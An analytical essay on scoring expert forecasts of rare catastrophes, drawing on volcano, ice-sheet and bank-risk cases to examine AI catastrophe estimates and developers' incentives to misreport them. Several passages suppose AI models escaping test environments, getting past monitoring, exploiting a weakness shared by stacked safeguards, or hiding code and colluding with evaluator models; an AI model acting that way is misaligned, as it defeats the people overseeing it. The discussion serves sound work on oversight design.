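An estimate of a very rare event can't be checked directly. Telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk takes hundreds of independent trials, and nobody can repeat a step that might end in catastrophe hundreds of times. Scientists have still used performance weights to estimate the risk of disasters. On the island of Montserrat, they forecast what a volcano would do next, so they could check many of their forecasts within a year. Nobody has been able to check estimates of how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea by 2100 in this way, and the upper estimate depends heavily on how analysts combine the experts' answers. For AI, the closest equivalent to the Montserrat forecasts would be forecasts of smaller failures that might precede a catastrophe.

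### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose one developer gives a step a 1% chance of catastrophe and another gives it 0.1%. If either figure is the true risk, the developer who gave it can expect a better Brier score than the other, but only by

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

per trial. For forecasts of 30% and 40%, the same calculation gives 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Luck also swamps so small an advantage. If the true risk is 1%, the difference between the two scores on one trial has a standard deviation of about 0.0018, which is 22 times its average.

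Comparing the probabilities that developers gave to what happened uses the evidence more efficiently. If one developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% per step and another puts it at 0.1%, a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the higher estimate by ten. A step without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the lower estimate by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right would then give the lower one a 50.2% chance. After ten steps without a catastrophe, the odds in its favour would still be only 1.09 to 1.

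The average evidence per trial, if 1% is right, is the relative entropy of the two forecasts:

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.01407

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20 = 2.996. If 1% is right, each trial gives 0.01407 of evidence on average, so the expected evidence reaches 2.996 after about 213 trials (2.996/0.01407). If 0.1% is right, each trial gives less evidence on average (0.00674), and it takes about 445 trials.

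| The two estimates | Trials if the higher is right | Trials if the lower is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 21 | 42 |
| 2% and 0.2% (C and A in the original example) | 106 | 221 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 213 | 445 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 2,135 | 4,470 |

Bank supervisors can test an estimate of the trading loss that a bank has a 1% chance of exceeding in a day, because every working day gives them another result. AI developers have no comparable series of results. If each step to a more capable system carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, 213 steps would carry an 88% chance of at least one. Most of the evidence would come from the event that the estimate was meant to help prevent. The steps would not be independent trials of the same risk either, since each new system is more capable than the last and a hidden flaw in a training method can carry over from one to the next.

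A developer could instead give probabilities for many different unlikely events, none of them catastrophic, to test how well it uses small numbers. If it gave each of 500 independent failures a 0.1% chance and was right, an average of 0.5 failures would occur. Five failures would suggest that events it rates at 0.1% happen closer to 1% of the time. But 500 questions is far more than any panel has answered, and the events in questions about AI tend to share causes, so they wouldn't be independent.

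### What a good range leaves out

The classical model's usual seed questions don't test small probabilities. Experts answer them with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, so they never state a probability below 5%, which is fifty times as large as a 0.1% risk.

Suppose two developers both give 20, 50 and 80 as their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a quantity. The first developer's beliefs follow a normal curve, which puts the chance of a value above 110 at 0.05%. The second developer's follow a curve with fatter tails (Student's *t* with two degrees of freedom), which puts it at 1.4%, or 28 times as high. If the two developers also give the same percentiles as each other on every seed question, they will always get the same score despite this difference.

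Experts also find extreme numbers awkward. Hanea and Nane write that people estimating a very small percentage sometimes give 0% as their 5% quantile. If coaching doesn't help, analysts usually add a tiny number, such as 10⁻⁸, to make the answer valid. This does little harm in a range for an ordinary quantity, but it is a problem for a probability of catastrophe, because the estimate is meant to show how far that probability is from zero.

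Hanea and Nane see no reason to think that good performance on one type of task carries over to another. In the two studies mentioned earlier, people who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other. Neither study involved small probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence here. Their result is still worrying for catastrophe estimates, because a disaster often requires several safeguards to fail together, and the chance of that depends on how strongly the failures are linked.

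### Soufrière Hills, Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, in the Caribbean, began erupting in July 1995. Its pyroclastic flows, fast currents of hot gas and rock, destroyed the main town, and the island's population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000. Scientists used structured questioning early in the eruption. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) drew on the judgments of five scientists in the UK and ten observatory staff. Three months later, a flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone.

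From December 1997 a panel of scientists, later a committee appointed by the UK government, assessed the danger, usually every six months. Aspinall and Wadge, who took part, describe this work in *Risk assessment case history* (2015). The members studied monitoring data, computer models and the history of similar volcanoes. They then gave probabilities for 10 to 30 possible events, such as a large collapse of the lava dome, typically over the next 12 months. The analysts used Cooke's model to combine the answers and a simulation to turn them into each resident's chance of being killed. They kept the method the same so that officials could compare assessments.

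In a typical question from *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), the committee estimated the probability that the first significant development in the next year would be the return of flowing lava. The median was 34.1%, with a range from 6.3% to 66.1%.

The scientists later compared 110 of these probabilities with what happened, using the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of a baseline)

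A positive score means the forecast beat the baseline.

| | Forecasts | Positive skill | Zero or negative skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 110 | 84 (76%) | 26 (24%) |
| Life-critical | 75 | 61 (81%) | 14 (19%) |

Both accounts give the life-critical success rate as 83%, but 61 out of 75 is 81%. Aspinall notes that the 14 failures included some important life-threatening scenarios. He labels the result "cautious", which suggests the committee overstated some dangers that did not occur.

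This is better evidence than anyone has for AI risk estimates, but it is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Aspinall and Wadge call the baseline "uninformed" and don't give its probabilities. Counting positive scores also ignores how large each success or failure was. Suppose the baseline gives ten events a 10% chance each, a forecaster gives each of them 1%, and one happens. The forecaster beats the baseline on nine of the ten events, but the one that happened makes the forecaster's total Brier score worse, 0.98 against 0.90. The forecasts also overlapped. Two 12-month forecasts made six months apart share half their period, so 110 forecasts about one volcano contain much less evidence than 110 independent ones.

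The published scores show that the committee's combined forecasts usually had some skill. They don't compare performance weights with equal weights, so a plain average of the same answers might have done as well.

The scores also did not test the estimated risk of death. As of 2014, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. Several flows had travelled further towards populated areas than earlier ones, and Aspinall and Wadge think they could easily have injured or killed people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. Aspinall and Wadge admit that few, if any, of the officials' decisions can be traced directly to specific advice from the committee. If the advice helped keep people away, it succeeded, but the absence of deaths can't show whether the estimated risks were right.

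### Ice sheets in 2100

The ice-sheet studies are closer to the AI problem, because the outcome was decades away and might involve a sudden collapse. For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013), Bamber and Aspinall invited 26 leading experts. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 of those answered the same questions again in 2012. They gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for how fast each of three ice sheets would be raising the sea level in 2100.

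Only four seed questions determined the weights, and Bamber and Aspinall say that more would have been desirable. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time would still have a 24% chance of including all four true values. In a panel of 13 experts this overconfident, about three would do so by luck. As mentioned earlier, two experts received all the weight in this study.

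The combined estimate was that the ice sheets would raise sea level by 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. Weighting alone made a clear difference to the answer on whether the recent loss of ice was a long-term trend or natural variation. With equal weights, the probability of a long-term trend was about 60% in both surveys. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012.

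*How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (de Vries and van de Wal, 2015) argued that the 84 cm figure was much less certain than it looked. The experts disagreed widely about the upper limits, especially for Antarctica. The performance-weighted limits lay near the top of the individual answers because a few experts with very high estimates happened to have high weights.

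De Vries and van de Wal also criticised the steps that followed. To add up the estimates for the three ice sheets, Bamber and Aspinall had fitted a smooth curve to each set of quantiles. The curve's shape depends on its lowest possible value, which nobody had asked the experts about. They read the experts' answers off the published graphs and tried other choices.

| Treatment of the answers | 95% quantile for the rise by 2100 |
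|---|---|
| Performance weights, as published | 84 cm |
| Same weights, curve fitted exactly to all three quantiles | 117 cm |
| Same weights, lowest possible rate set at −3 mm a year for each ice sheet | 70 cm |
| All experts equal, median of the resulting upper estimates | 53 cm |

The change from 84 to 53 cm can't be attributed to the weights alone, because the last method also replaced the pooled distribution with a median. A median can hide a minority's high estimates. If nine experts give a disaster a 1% chance and one gives it 40%, the plain average is 4.9% and the median is 1%. Choosing between them means deciding how much one dissenter should count, and that choice can affect the result as much as the weights do.

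Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* that the critics had misinterpreted the weighting scheme. They also discussed the use of consensus and the fitting of the curves. The critics were clearly wrong to write that the weights involved the experts' ratings of their own expertise, because Bamber and Aspinall had set the weights from the four seed questions. But the difficulty remains that four questions gave a few people great influence over the upper limit.

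Performance weights can also lower the upper end of the range. Aspinall describes a study for Kuwait's compensation claim after the Gulf War, in which six experts' best estimates of the number of deaths ran from 13 to 2,874. Weighting the experts equally gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range of 18 to 400. Weighting them by performance gave 35, with a range of 16 to 54.

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) was a later, larger ice-sheet study. Its panel is probably the one with 20 experts and 16 seed questions whose weights were so unstable in the cross-validation described earlier. Its results supported planning for a total sea-level rise of more than two metres this century. In a University of Bristol announcement, Aspinall said that looking only at the "likely" range could lead to a poor evaluation of the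 true risks. He is right that planners need the upper end of the range, but the seed questions help least there.

### How AI compares

| | Montserrat | Ice sheets | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Most forecasts come due within a year | Yearly measurements, but the target is in 2100 | Tests and incidents within months, nothing on catastrophe itself |
| Stability | One volcano, though its behaviour changes | Slow change, with possible sudden thresholds | New and more capable systems every few months |
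| Independence | A committee separate from the observatory's daily work | Scientists answering separately from similar evidence | A few companies using similar methods, each judging its own products |

Aspinall and Wadge consider a risk assessment for Montserrat valid only until the next significant event, because that event changes the conditions behind the probabilities. A comparable rule for AI might make an estimate expire whenever a developer finished a much more capable model. Some estimates of catastrophe would then expire before the answers to the seed questions meant to weight them were known.

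Another difference from the volcano is that AI developers can respond to forecasts, by adding safeguards after a warning or moving faster after reassurance. A forecast may therefore help prevent the event it describes, which may make its author look wrong.

Another of Aspinall's cases shows how a whole panel can share a mistake. Experts on XMRV, a virus that some scientists suspected of infecting people, were weighted by their answers to 15 seed questions. Their weighted estimate was that one person in 126 worldwide carried the virus, with a range that went down to about one in 452,000. Researchers have since concluded that the apparent infections came from laboratory contamination, so even the bottom of the range was too high. Weighting only shifts influence between experts, so it could not correct a premise they all shared. AI developers may also share premises, such as that a model which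 behaves well in tests will behave well in use.

### Precursors and near misses

If catastrophes are too rare to count, an analyst can ask about the events that might come before one. Volcanologists do this routinely. Aspinall shows a network of linked probabilities for whether the Montserrat eruption would restart:

| Observations entered | Probability that the eruption restarts |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
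| High gas output and swelling deep underground | 42.1% |
| The same, plus low-frequency earthquakes | 63.0% |

Together the signs multiply the odds of a restart by nearly six. Instruments can detect each sign, so an analyst could score experts on whether they had expected it. The factor of six can't be scored this way, because it depends on the network's assumptions about how often such signs come before an eruption.

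Most warning signs are not followed by a disaster. For Santorini in Greece, where the ground was swelling in 2012, a similar network gave about a 70% chance of no eruption (37.4% for nothing happening and 32.4% for magma that failed to reach the surface) and a 29.8% chance of a flow or dome of lava. The chance of an explosion as the first event was 0.37%. At that rate, about one in 270 such episodes would start with an explosion, so the estimate for the most dangerous branch is again hard to check against outcomes.

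For AI, the precursors might be models getting past their monitoring or breaking into outside systems, as some did in 2026. The estimate then has two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance of the precursor × chance of catastrophe if it occurs + chance of catastrophe without it

Comparing a developer's estimates with each other is one check that doesn't require waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose developer A puts the overall risk of catastrophe within a year at 0.2%. A also gives a 30% chance that a model will escape its test environment in that year, and a 2% chance that such an escape would lead to catastrophe before the year ends. Those last two estimates imply a risk of at least 0.6%, three times A's overall figure, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. Estimates that pass this check can still be inaccurate, since they may all be too low.

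Near misses can also limit the second part of the estimate, the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. If 30 independent escapes have all ended without one, a chance above about 9.5% per escape becomes implausible, because it would have made that outcome less than 5% likely. This is evidence against an estimate of 30%, but it can't distinguish 1% from 0.1%. It also applies only to escapes like those 30. A stronger system might be much harder to contain, and the earlier record would then make people too confident.

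Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can produce an estimate of a very small risk from much less data, but the estimate can be far too low if the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose a model tries to leave its test environment in one run out of 20, and three safeguards each stop nine attempts in ten. If they fail independently, the chance of a full escape in any run is 0.05 × 0.1³, or one in 20,000. If, however, the model finds a weakness that all three share in one attempt out of 50, the chance rises to about one in 1,000, although each safeguard still stops nearly nine attempts in ten. A test of 1,000 runs would include about 50 attempts, and in 36% of such tests the model would never find the shared weakness.

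Extrapolating over time has a similar problem. Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise would grow linearly from 0.9 mm a year in 2010. Their median path would then reach about 1.9 mm a year in 2030 and their upper path about 4.6 mm, so we could soon tell the two apart by measurement. But if the ice loses mass slowly at first and then collapses, we could infer little about 2100 from a reading of 1.9 mm a year in 2030. Similarly, years of mild precursors would not be strong evidence against the view, mentioned earlier, that great danger will follow several ordinary years of AI progress.

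Knowing how a rare event could happen helps in choosing what to watch. *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) identifies the support that floating ice shelves give to the ice behind them as the main uncertainty about Antarctic ice movement this century. Measurements of those shelves should therefore be more informative than another year of data on total melt. Developers could likewise say in advance which observations would most change their estimates of catastrophe, and by how much.

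The closer a precursor is to catastrophe, the fewer assumptions it takes to connect the two, but the less often it occurs. Distinguishing a 10% rate of unauthorised actions from a 1% rate takes 21 to 42 independent trials, which an outside tester could run quickly. An analyst would learn far more about catastrophe from real escapes that people contain only at the last moment, but a responsible developer would try to prevent these, and if it succeeded there would be too few to score.

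## Would developers answer honestly?

Scoring rewards developers for honest answers to seed questions, but it gives them no reason to be honest about catastrophe. A developer can gain influence by forecasting test results well, then use it to push the pooled estimate of catastrophic risk in the direction that suits its business. Banks have had a similar opportunity, because regulators let them estimate their own trading risks. They appear to have under-reported those risks when they were short of capital, even though regulators compared the estimates with each day's losses.

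### What A gains by shading its estimate

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the forecaster's best strategy only if someone scores the question, the forecaster cares only about the score, and the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The catastrophe question fails the first condition. Cooke requires the weights to follow a proper scoring rule partly to discourage "gaming" by experts who tilt their answers towards a result they want. But the weights depend only on answers to the seed questions, so they can't discourage experts from tilting their answers to the target question.

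Suppose developer A from the original example, with 67% of the weight, privately puts the risk at 1.5%. B still says 10% and C still says 2%, and a regulator forbids any step with a pooled risk above 1%. If A reports 1.5%, the pooled estimate is 1.67% and the step is forbidden. A could instead report 0.2%, which would lower the pooled estimate to 0.79% and allow the step without changing A's seed scores.

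A false estimate moves the pooled estimate by the developer's weight times the size of the distortion, which here is 0.67 × 1.3, or about 0.9 percentage points. With equal weights the shift would be about 0.4 points, so A's good record doubles the effect of the same lie.

Scoring the estimate years later would do little to keep developers honest. Under the Brier score, a developer that believes the risk is 1.5% but reports 0.2% worsens its expected score by (0.015 − 0.002)² = 0.000169. At a penalty of $1 billion per point, the lie would cost it $169,000 on average, which is trivial next to the value of a new model. It may also be impossible to collect the penalty after a catastrophe. If the developer pays only when no catastrophe happens, it would minimize its penalty by reporting zero, whatever it believes.

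### Wanting to proceed, or wanting a rival delayed

Developers may also have reasons to exaggerate the risks. A developer that has fallen behind gains time if a regulator delays the leader. The leader might welcome an industry-wide pause if it stops others from catching up.

The next table shows how far each developer alone could move the pooled estimate from 0.79%, assuming the original estimates (0.2%, 10% and 2%) are honest.

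| Developer | Pool if it says 0% | Pool if it says 100% | Answer needed to push the pool above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7% | 68% | Just over 0.5% |
| B | 0.8% | 0.9% | None is high enough |
| C | 0.1% | 33% | Just over 2.6% |

A developer can move the pooled estimate much more by exaggerating than by understating, because an estimate that is already low has little room to fall. Under equal weights, any of the three could raise the pooled estimate above 30% by itself. Under performance weights, B no longer could because its record is poor, but A and C still could. Either could block a rival's step by raising its own estimate less than one percentage point, and an outsider couldn't distinguish that from an honest change of mind.

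### Outcomes that developers control

Developers can also influence the answers to seed questions. A company chooses its release dates, defines its own risk levels, sets its prices and decides how hard to look for dangerous capabilities. It can make a forecast of "no dangerous capability found" come true by testing less.

A few such questions can change the weights a lot. Three of C's 20 true values were above its 95% quantiles. Suppose two of those were the release date and price of C's own next model, and C had released it earlier and charged less to bring both inside its ranges. C's four bins would then hold 2, 7, 10 and 1 true values. Its calibration score would rise from 0.27 to 0.71, its weight from 32% to 56%, and the pooled estimate from 0.79% to 1.2%, although C would know no more about catastrophe than before.

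Questions about failures could reward a developer for leaving problems unfixed. If a developer forecasts 10 to 30 unauthorised actions in a set of tests, then fixes the model so that it takes none, the forecast counts as a miss. The harm to its reputation from real failures probably outweighs the benefit of a slightly better score, but question writers should still avoid creating this incentive.

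### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

A published forecast can also change what other people do. A warning may help prevent the event it describes, but a forecast that someone will soon break a model's protections may attract people who want to try.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied which announcements give forecasters the best expected score in such cases. Let *f*(*p*) be the probability that a forecaster gives an event after announcing the probability *p*. The announcement is honest if *f*(*p*) = *p*, making *p* a fixed point of *f*. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which exactly one honest announcement exists and another announcement has a better expected score. If *f* is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class of functions, the best-scoring announcement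 is almost never honest unless it is 0 or 1.

For example, suppose forecasts are graded with the Brier score, the honest forecast of a security breach is 20%, and each percentage point added to the forecast changes the chance of a breach by a fifth of a percentage point.

| Effect of the forecast | Chance of a breach after forecast *p* | Best-scoring forecast | Chance of a breach after that forecast |
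|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings lead to prevention | 24% − 0.2*p* | 24% | 19% |
| Forecasts attract attackers | 16% + 0.2*p* | 10% | 18% |

The Brier score is better on average when an outcome is easier to predict, so in both cases the forecaster gains by making a breach less likely. The forecaster does this by exaggerating the risk where warnings lead to prevention and understating it where forecasts attract attackers. The lower chance of a breach is welcome, but in the second case anyone who relies on the forecast will think the risk is little more than half its actual size.

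For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the right scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. But under such a rule, a human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and only a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error below a certain minimum, which grows with the forecaster's influence. In their simulations with five outcomes and a version of the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the forecaster's real beliefs. The simulated worlds were very simple, so this shows only that the error can be more than negligible.

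These results don't apply directly to the classical model, which scores a whole series of answers at once. But they show that a proper score doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy when the forecast itself can have an effect.

The catastrophe estimate is meant to affect the outcome, because the regulator uses it to decide whether a step goes ahead. This can make it impossible to forecast correctly what will actually happen. Suppose a step would carry a 5% risk if it went ahead, and the regulator blocks any step with a forecast above 1%. A forecast above 1% would be too high, because the regulator would block the step and the risk would be zero, while a forecast of 1% or less would be too low, because the step would go ahead and the risk would be 5%.

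Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that asking a conditional question can solve this part of the problem. The answer to "What is the risk if the step goes ahead?" is 5%, whatever the regulator then does. But the ordinary proper scoring rules still fail in general, because the forecast affects which condition is met, and so which answers can be scored. In the example, the regulator blocks the step because of the honest answer of 5%, so nobody ever checks that answer.

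Oesterheld and colleagues describe a remedy, which they attribute to Chen and others, in which the decision maker chooses partly at random so that every option might be tested. A regulator that did this would sometimes have to permit a step it thinks is too dangerous. Choosing at random is acceptable for advertisements, but not when a bad choice could be catastrophic. Boeken and colleagues also prove that the incentives can work if the forecaster's score matches how good the outcome is for the decision maker. A company that wants to sell a product would need a very large payment or penalty before its interests matched the public's.

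### What banks did

International banking rules contain the closest working example of checking a company's own risk estimates. Each day, a bank that uses its own model must estimate its value-at-risk, the trading loss it has only a 1% chance of exceeding the next day. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors count the days on which losses exceeded that estimate, called exceptions, over 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions.

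| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier applied to the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92, rising with each exception |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also stop the bank from using its model. To close some obvious loopholes, the rules count a day with missing data as an exception. They also require the bank to compare its estimate both with its actual result and with what it would have earned by leaving its positions unchanged, and they use whichever comparison gives more exceptions. A single trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to use a standard formula instead of the bank's model.

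*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly observations of large banks in the US, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013, when the zones had the same boundaries. Accurate estimates would produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 in the calm years from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 in the crisis years from 2007 to 2009, although their average for the whole period was close to accurate, at 0.54.

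A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity capital was followed by 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the average number. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself at other times and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. Even if a bank with less capital held riskier assets, that alone shouldn't produce more exceptions, because an honest estimate would rise with the risk.

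Another explanation is that the banks' models happened to fail just as the banks were losing money. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and amber zones. A bank just inside the amber zone already faces much of the extra supervision, so it has less to lose by under-reporting again. These banks had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just inside the green zone. Some of that gap may come from bad models staying bad, but the link with low capital was also stronger just inside the amber zone. It was also stronger for banks with larger trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under stress. These patterns make deliberate under-reporting the more likely explanation, though they don't prove what any one bank intended.

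The penalty is weak because it comes late and may not come at all. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows that an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone by bad luck. If losses exceed a model's estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model still has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. If losses follow a normal curve, a bank would reach that 2% rate by understating its value-at-risk by about 12%.

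When a bank has five exceptions, its multiplier rises by 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70, which roughly cancels the understatement from then on. The Basel Committee set the increases mainly to restore the intended level of capital, with some allowance for unusually large losses. The bank keeps whatever it saved before the increase, so a bank that expects to raise capital more cheaply next year may gain by under-reporting now.

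Bank staff can understate risk without inventing a number, because they choose how to estimate volatility and how different assets move together, and several choices may be defensible. Begley and colleagues found that reported risk responded less to recent market volatility when banks had less capital. Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe leaves far more room for choice, so a developer could reach a convenient number through a series of reasonable-looking assumptions without anyone lying.

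Like the calibration score, the test ignores how far off a miss was, so it reveals little about very large losses. Suppose two banks both correctly estimate that they have a 1% chance of losing more than $100 million in a day. If the first bank's results follow a normal curve, its loss on the worst day in 10,000 will be about $160 million. If the second bank's follow a curve with fatter tails (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), its loss will be about $490 million. Both banks can expect the same number of exceptions. A 250-day test has only a 2.5% chance of including a day that bad, and would count it as one exception.

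The current standard bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, according to a companion chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*. Capital therefore depends on the size of large losses, but the test described above still uses value-at-risk. Countries are applying the standard at different times. In June 2026 the European Commission expected the UK to allow internal models under the new rules from 2028, and said the US had reopened its proposal in March without giving a start date. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* (2026) reported that the EU would apply the rules from 1 January 2027, softened for three years, unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. Many banks may avoid the test altogether. *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes,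 2026) reports that risk managers expect few trading desks to use internal models even after further reform.

AI regulators would start from a weaker position than bank supervisors did. In the period that Begley and colleagues studied, supervisors tested a figure each day that was closely tied to the one that set the bank's capital. AI regulators would test a developer's seed answers, but not the risk estimate that determines whether it can proceed. The bank evidence also suggests that regulators should be most suspicious when an honest answer would hurt the company most. For a developer, that might be just before a launch that its investors are waiting for.

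### Safeguards and what they cost

If outsiders write and settle the seed questions, as in the specimen set, they can also decide how much testing is done, so that a developer can't make its forecast come true by testing less. This costs money and requires access to models, sometimes before release. The developer still chooses its release dates, so questions about those should not count toward its own score.

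Sealing the answers prevents copying and stops a seed forecast from changing its own outcome through publicity. Sealing the catastrophe estimates too, before anyone knows the weights, makes precise manipulation harder, because C can calculate that 2.6% is enough to block a step only if it knows A's estimate and both weights. Even without those numbers, C knows that a higher answer makes a block more likely. Sealing also delays warnings that other people could act on, so a government should be able to read the answers immediately.

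Asking developers about rivals' models removes most of their control over the outcomes. These questions work best when companies share some information about their plans, but Belfield notes that sharing commercially sensitive information privately among competitors may raise concerns under competition law. That is another reason to send the information through a government.

Developers could also estimate the risk of catastrophe for their own next step and for a rival's comparable one. If developer A says 0.2% for itself and 5% for developer B, it has to explain a 25-fold difference. If A has better safeguards, it could show them to the regulator. A developer that understates both risks, or exaggerates both, would pass this check. Excluding A's estimate from decisions about its own step would remove one conflict of interest, but it would leave the decision to rivals that might benefit from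 a delay.

Limits on weights reduce how much any one company can gain. The next table uses the earlier case in which A believes the risk is 1.5% and says 0.2%. The independent forecasters in the last two rows estimate the risk at 3%.

| Rule | Pool if A is honest | Pool if A says 0.2% | Effect of the lie (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.9 |
| No developer above 40%, excess goes to other developers | 3.4% | 2.9% | 0.5 |
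| No developer above 40%, excess goes to independent forecasters | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| Half the total weight goes to independent forecasters | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.4 |

With only three developers, a 40% cap leaves B with 20% of the weight despite its terrible record, because A and C both reach the cap. B could then block any step by exaggerating the risk. Giving the weight above the cap to independent forecasters avoids this. They have no product to release, but they see less of the evidence than developers do, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament even superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Whoever appoints the forecasters can also influence the result by choosing people whose views are already known.

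Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems, could be independent and still see the evidence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators could check whether the estimate a company submits matches the one its managers use internally. This is one of the few ways to catch a false estimate before a catastrophe, though companies might respond by writing less down. The evaluators' independence would depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they can report to a regulator without the company's approval.

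Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, goes further and proposes replacing developers' forecasts with forecasts by AI models. A public or independent body would run several models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would forecast dangerous events up to a year ahead, and a high enough probability would trigger regulation, possibly a pause. To protect trade secrets, the models would run in secure environments and release only their probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator.

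Abaluck would first test the evaluators on seed questions about more frequent events, such as release dates, scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents. In his comparison, the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but still worse than superforecasters, so he would also use human forecasts for now.

This keeps the developer from skewing the final number, but if an evaluator's forecast can stop a training run, the company still has a reason to hide evidence from the evaluator. Abaluck proposes regular audits and penalties for deliberate concealment, including fines, loss of permission to train models, and criminal liability. Investigators can show that someone withheld a test result much more easily than they can show that a company didn't believe its own 0.2% estimate. He also worries that the AI systems under evaluation might hide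 code or collude with the evaluators, and suggests using several evaluator models without telling developers which ones. Even then, nobody could check the evaluators' estimates of catastrophe any better than the developers' own.
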